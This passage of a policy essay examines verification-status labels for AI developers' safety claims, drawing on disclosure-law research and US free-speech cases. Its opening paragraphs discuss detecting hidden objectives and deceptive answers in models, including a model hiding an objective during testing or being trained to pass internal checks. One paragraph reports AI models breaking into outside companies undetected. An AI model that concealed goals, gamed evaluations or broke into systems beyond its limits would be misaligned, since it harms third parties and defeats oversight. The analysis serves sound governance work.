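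Researchers can estimate that rate by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other teams to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the model's data. They also cite research in which a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. These results are encouraging, but an objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

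Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well as test their behaviour. They propose a trial in which an outside evaluator would repeat three kinds of internal analysis on secure hardware and publish the results even if the analyses failed. They consider this practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but say some of it is not yet practical for the largest models.

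The strongest objection identified in the proposal is that evidence from inside a model may be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific, and that a developer could train a model to pass that kind of check too. The proposed response is to require the three analyses to agree and, if the trial fails, to narrow the claims that governments ask developers to support. The trial is also limited because it is designed for claims such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which an evaluator can also test directly. It would not establish that a model has no hidden objectives of any kind.

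A developer could instead claim that its safeguards would limit the damage even if the model had a hidden objective. It would design the safeguards to do this, then ask outsiders to attack them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question from the one posed in some laws. But it may be the more useful question for a reader who mainly wants to know whether the system is safe to use.

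A label for a claim about hidden objectives should cover only what somebody observed. Norrland would have to replace "Larch 2 has no hidden objectives" with a narrower claim, such as "Larch 2 showed no sign of a hidden objective in 1,200 test conversations". Its label could read:

> **Third-party checked.** Harbour Lab wrote and ran these tests on Larch 2.0 but did not examine the model's internal workings. The tests cannot rule out an objective that the model hides during testing. Norrland chose and paid Harbour Lab. Date: 27 November 2026.

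If Norrland insisted on the original sentence, it would have to label it self-reported, because it goes further than anything Harbour Lab found.

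## Whether the label should be compulsory

Lawmakers could leave verification labels voluntary, make them compulsory, require outside checks, or ban claims that nobody outside the developer has checked. Suppose nobody outside Norrland has checked its claim that Larch 2 poses a low risk of breaking into company networks.

Norrland may print the sentence without a label if labels are voluntary, but must add "self-reported" if status labels are compulsory. If outside checks are compulsory, the law lists the risks that matter, and Norrland must have an outsider examine its work on network attacks before release, even if it never planned to publish anything about them. If unchecked claims are banned, Norrland must leave the sentence out until it has been checked, but it doesn't have to get a check.

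| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labels | Careful developers can show that outsiders checked their work | Almost none | Developers label the checked claims and leave the others bare |
| Compulsory status labels | Readers can see which claims nobody outside has checked | Staff time to list claims and keep the labels current | Readers skip the labels or misunderstand them |
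| Compulsory outside checks | An outsider may find errors that the developer missed or hid | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per audit, and perhaps a later release | Developers buy the most lenient check the law accepts |
| Ban on unchecked claims | Every published claim has had some outside check | Readers lose accurate results that nobody has checked yet | Developers publish less, or write more vaguely |

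Lawmakers can combine these. A compulsory label fits easily with compulsory checks, because readers would still need to know which claims the checker examined.

### The case for compulsion

Labelling costs far less than an audit. Suppose Norrland's system card contains 150 claims, and an employee costing $200 an hour needs 20 minutes to label each one. Labelling them all would cost $10,000, while Brundage and colleagues put the cheapest kind of audit at $300,000 to $600,000. The labelling figures are guesses, but the total would have to be thirty times higher to reach even the low end of that range.

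A compulsory label would also cover developers that would otherwise disclose nothing. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) points out that companies may disclose too little because disclosure costs them more than they gain from it, even when the public would gain a great deal. Voluntary labels would also differ from one developer to the next. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) argues that only a government can compel disclosure and require everyone to use the same measures, format and timing.

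The third argument is that labels would make enforcement easier. The advocacy group ARI complains that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply, so the state must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. Labels would give all of them a specific claim to test. If a label names Harbour Lab and a date, for example, a reporter can ask Harbour Lab to confirm it. The authorities could concentrate on the smaller number of claims labelled as checked. They could mostly ignore those marked "self-reported", since a developer gains little by pretending that nobody checked its work.

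However, a label only helps with what a developer chooses to publish. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) discusses hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the public learned about in July 2026 only because the companies disclosed it. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and nobody had detected it. No label on a system card would have revealed the break-ins. Freedman and Hadfield use this to make a good argument for compulsory checks.

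### Objections and replies

A label may reassure people more than it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. After an accident, a developer could cite the label "third-party checked" in its defence. The best reply is that the same claim without a label can reassure people just as falsely, and that a good label states what the checker examined and concluded. This reply holds only for people who read beyond "third-party checked". The objection is much weaker against the label "self-reported", because a developer can't cite it as evidence of an outside check.

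Readers could miss the important labels if there are too many. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites a study in which expert handicappers predicted horse races. They grew more confident as they received more facts, but predicted no better with 40 facts than with five. A developer could avoid much of this problem by putting the claims its release decision depends on, with their labels, on one page and leaving the other labels in the body of the document for specialists and software.

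The shortage of evaluators is a serious objection to compulsory checks and to a ban, but not to a compulsory label. Freedman and Hadfield reply that compulsory checks would create a market and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed verification bodies, but the prediction is reasonable over several years. In the meantime, developers facing a legal deadline would use whichever evaluators were available, including poor ones.

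Small developers have a different complaint, that the label could make their models look more dangerous just because they have less money. A developer that cannot afford an audit would print "self-reported", while a richer rival would print "third-party checked". Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does below $500 million in revenue, but a small company with a very capable model could then leave its claims unlabelled.

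Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The label should cover only the version the developer released, because the developer cannot take responsibility for what others do to the model afterwards. Somebody may remove the safeguards within days. Open-weight developers' safety claims are easier to verify in one respect, since outsiders can rerun many of their tests without asking permission.

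The hardest objection to answer is that a compulsory label may lead developers to publish fewer claims. Weil and colleagues describe research on hospitals that had to report only some aspects of patient safety. This requirement may have increased the unreported risks or discouraged hospitals from admitting high-risk patients. A developer might similarly polish the results it has to label and neglect those it can leave out. To limit this, the law could require developers to publish a minimum set of results as well as label them. California already makes large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so they could not avoid a label on those assessments by publishing nothing. But they could still stop publishing results that no law requires, such as how often a model is dishonest. If that happened on a large scale, the label would do more harm than good.

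### Where the comparison with reviews breaks down

The EU rule can require a trader to describe its own checks on reviews because other people write them, so the trader adds some evidence when it compares them with its sales records. An AI developer writes its own safety claims, and its assurance that it has double-checked them adds little. An AI rule therefore has to require developers to disclose what checks someone else has made.

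The facts being verified also differ. The shop's records can usually settle whether someone bought the kettle. Whether Larch 2 poses a low risk depends on its tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill, and two competent evaluators may disagree. "Verified purchase" therefore describes a check fairly completely, while "verified safety claim" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs.

Product reviews also come in large numbers, so a single notice covering all of them may be enough, since one fake among 500 hardly changes a kettle's average rating. But a system card may contain only one sentence about biological weapons, so that sentence needs its own label.

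The most important difference is who gets hurt. A shopper misled about a kettle loses what they paid for it, but if Norrland is wrong about Larch 2, the victims may be companies that never bought the model or saw its system card. Better-informed customers protect those companies only indirectly, by putting pressure on Norrland. Weil and colleagues give mercury in food as an example of a risk that calls for a ban instead of disclosure, because people would respond to the information in different ways and some would remain in unacceptable danger. A label would likewise be the wrong remedy for a model that really could help somebody build a weapon.

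A legal duty to state whether and how anyone checked a claim, with "nobody did" as a lawful answer, makes as much sense for AI safety claims as for consumer reviews. But it would protect the public less than the comparison with shopping suggests.

### What research on disclosure laws predicts

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, are the best-known critics of compulsory disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". They found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, then surveyed studies of how such rules perform in lending, medicine and other fields. They concluded that the rules regularly fail because the method itself is flawed. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice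 it, understand it and use it well.

*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, by Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), argues that disclosure does harm partly by driving out better regulation. It urges policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then ask what would help. A legislature that required AI labels might think it had dealt with AI safety. There is some evidence against this, since California's disclosure law did not stop Illinois from requiring audits a year later. But nobody knows what California would have done without the disclosure law.

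Their argument is aimed at standard information given to novices facing an unfamiliar decision. They stress that experts recognise patterns novices can't see, which suggests that a label read by insurers and regulators is more likely to work. But they also cite a survey of the specialists who choose health plans for large employers. Only about a fifth used any system to weigh the trade-offs, and 12 per cent chose on a single factor such as cost. Insurers could use a "third-party checked" label just as crudely.

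Critics writing in The Regulatory Review, an online publication, replied that the two professors had gone too far. One scholar accused them of ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work, and another contributor pointed to specific successes. A third essay accepted that disclosure fails but blamed governments that use it as a "fig leaf" for not regulating. That criticism is a reason not to substitute the label for outside checks, but it is hardly a reason against using both.

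In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared 18 disclosure policies. They found many ineffective or even counterproductive, but thought such policies could succeed if the information was accurate, the rules kept ahead of loopholes, and the design started from what ordinary people need.

Two of their earlier examples show why disclosure works in some cases and not in others. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved. Diners see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can go to another restaurant. Disclosure of medical errors in American hospitals went badly because it often takes an investigation to tell an error from bad luck, few people witness one, and patients mostly choose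 hospitals on their doctors' advice.

An AI safety claim resembles the medical error, because experts have to argue about what happened and what it means. Its verification status is closer to the restaurant grade, because it is usually easy to establish whether Harbour Lab ran a test. This difference is the best theoretical reason to require disclosure of the status rather than a safety score. The table applies the main conditions from this research to a compulsory status label.

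| Condition for success | Would an AI status label meet it? |
|---|---|
| Readers value the information and have a real choice | Partly. Insurers and business buyers can refuse a deal, but the public cannot opt out of the risk |
| It reaches readers when and where they decide | Yes beside the claim, but not for people who hear about the claim on the news |
| Readers understand it | Doubtful for "self-reported" alone, more likely for a plain sentence |
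| There is an agreed measure | Mostly for who checked the claim, but not for how deep the check went |
| Companies notice readers' reactions and care about them | Probably, if large customers or insurers ask for checks |
| An agency can oversee the system | Uncertain, since the agency would need staff to contact evaluators and compare documents |
| The rules keep up with attempts to avoid them | Unknown, because no such rule exists yet |

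The condition about choice is the biggest problem. Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to. People at risk from a stranger's use of Larch 2 have even less choice.

But companies sometimes react before readers do. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. A developer that doesn't want to print "self-reported" beside its most important claim might commission a check in advance, even if few readers would have noticed the label. By Fung and colleagues' standard, the label would then have had an effect, but it would be effective only if the extra checks made the claims more reliable or the models safer.

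### What American free-speech law allows

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so a developer could challenge a compulsory label under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
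- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech such as advertising, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this test survive.

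The result therefore depends heavily on which test the court chooses. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content. The state called this a transparency measure about a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no economic motive to write them and would have had to reveal their opinions on fiercely disputed topics. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked those provisions. It did not decide whether the state could require companies to disclose their existing terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

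The first test of an AI disclosure law is under way in the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling before the end of 2026, and none appears to have come by early December.

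A Ninth Circuit climate ruling of 9 November 2026 hints at how the court might treat a compulsory label. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that large companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court held that California probably could not make them report their financial risks from climate change, or indirect emissions from sources they do not own or control, such as suppliers. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls this a partial victory for the business groups that sued. Before the ruling, FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* had predicted a clearer line between "compelled data and compelled narrative". The ruling roughly fits that prediction, but indirect emissions are also numbers,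 so a requirement to disclose a figure may still be blocked.

A bare status label looks fairly strong by these standards. "Nobody outside Norrland has checked this score" is a factual statement about what work Norrland commissioned on a product it sells. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to require facts instead of judgements and to avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue, and this label fits that advice. A label that rated the model's risk would be much weaker. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists also disagree about the dangers of AI.

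A compulsory label is legally vulnerable in two ways. First, a system card is not plainly an advertisement, so a developer could argue that it is a scientific document and that the labelling law should face strict scrutiny. The state could answer that the card describes a particular product and that the developer gains commercially from publishing it. Second, the label would include the evaluator's opinion. Readers need to know that Harbour Lab thought two hours per attempt was too short, but a law that made Norrland print this would compel it to publish a criticism of itself. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring only a link to the evaluator's own statement, though fewer people would read it.

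A ban on unchecked claims would probably be the hardest of the four policies to defend, because it would suppress statements that may be true. Compulsory checks mainly regulate what a company does, so they should raise fewer free-speech problems, unless the law also requires the company to publish the results.

### Who supports what

The public argument is mostly about compulsory outside checks. No leading developer appears to have taken a position on compulsory labels for individual claims.

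Several developers have asked for outside testing of some kind. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backs the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Elon Musk wants leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models. A rival would have the skills to test a model thoroughly, but would have a motive to find fault, or to be lenient in the hope of being treated the same way.

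Developers are more divided on compulsory disclosure. Musk's xAI is fighting California's AB 2013 in court, while CAIDP says that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with it. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, defends the law as a regulation of "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, but its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief in favour of greater transparency. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that 28 scholars and civil-society groups joined another brief supporting the law.

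Evaluators such as Apollo Research generally favour more outside checking, which would also bring them more work. Civil-society groups mostly see disclosure as a start. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard, and quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which concluded that transparency needs independent verification. Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough". Legislators in several states and in Congress have since proposed or passed rules on outside checks, but none of the main bills focuses on labels.

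Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen said the evaluators' work could end up as "a checkbox exercise" without agreed measurements, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what they find.
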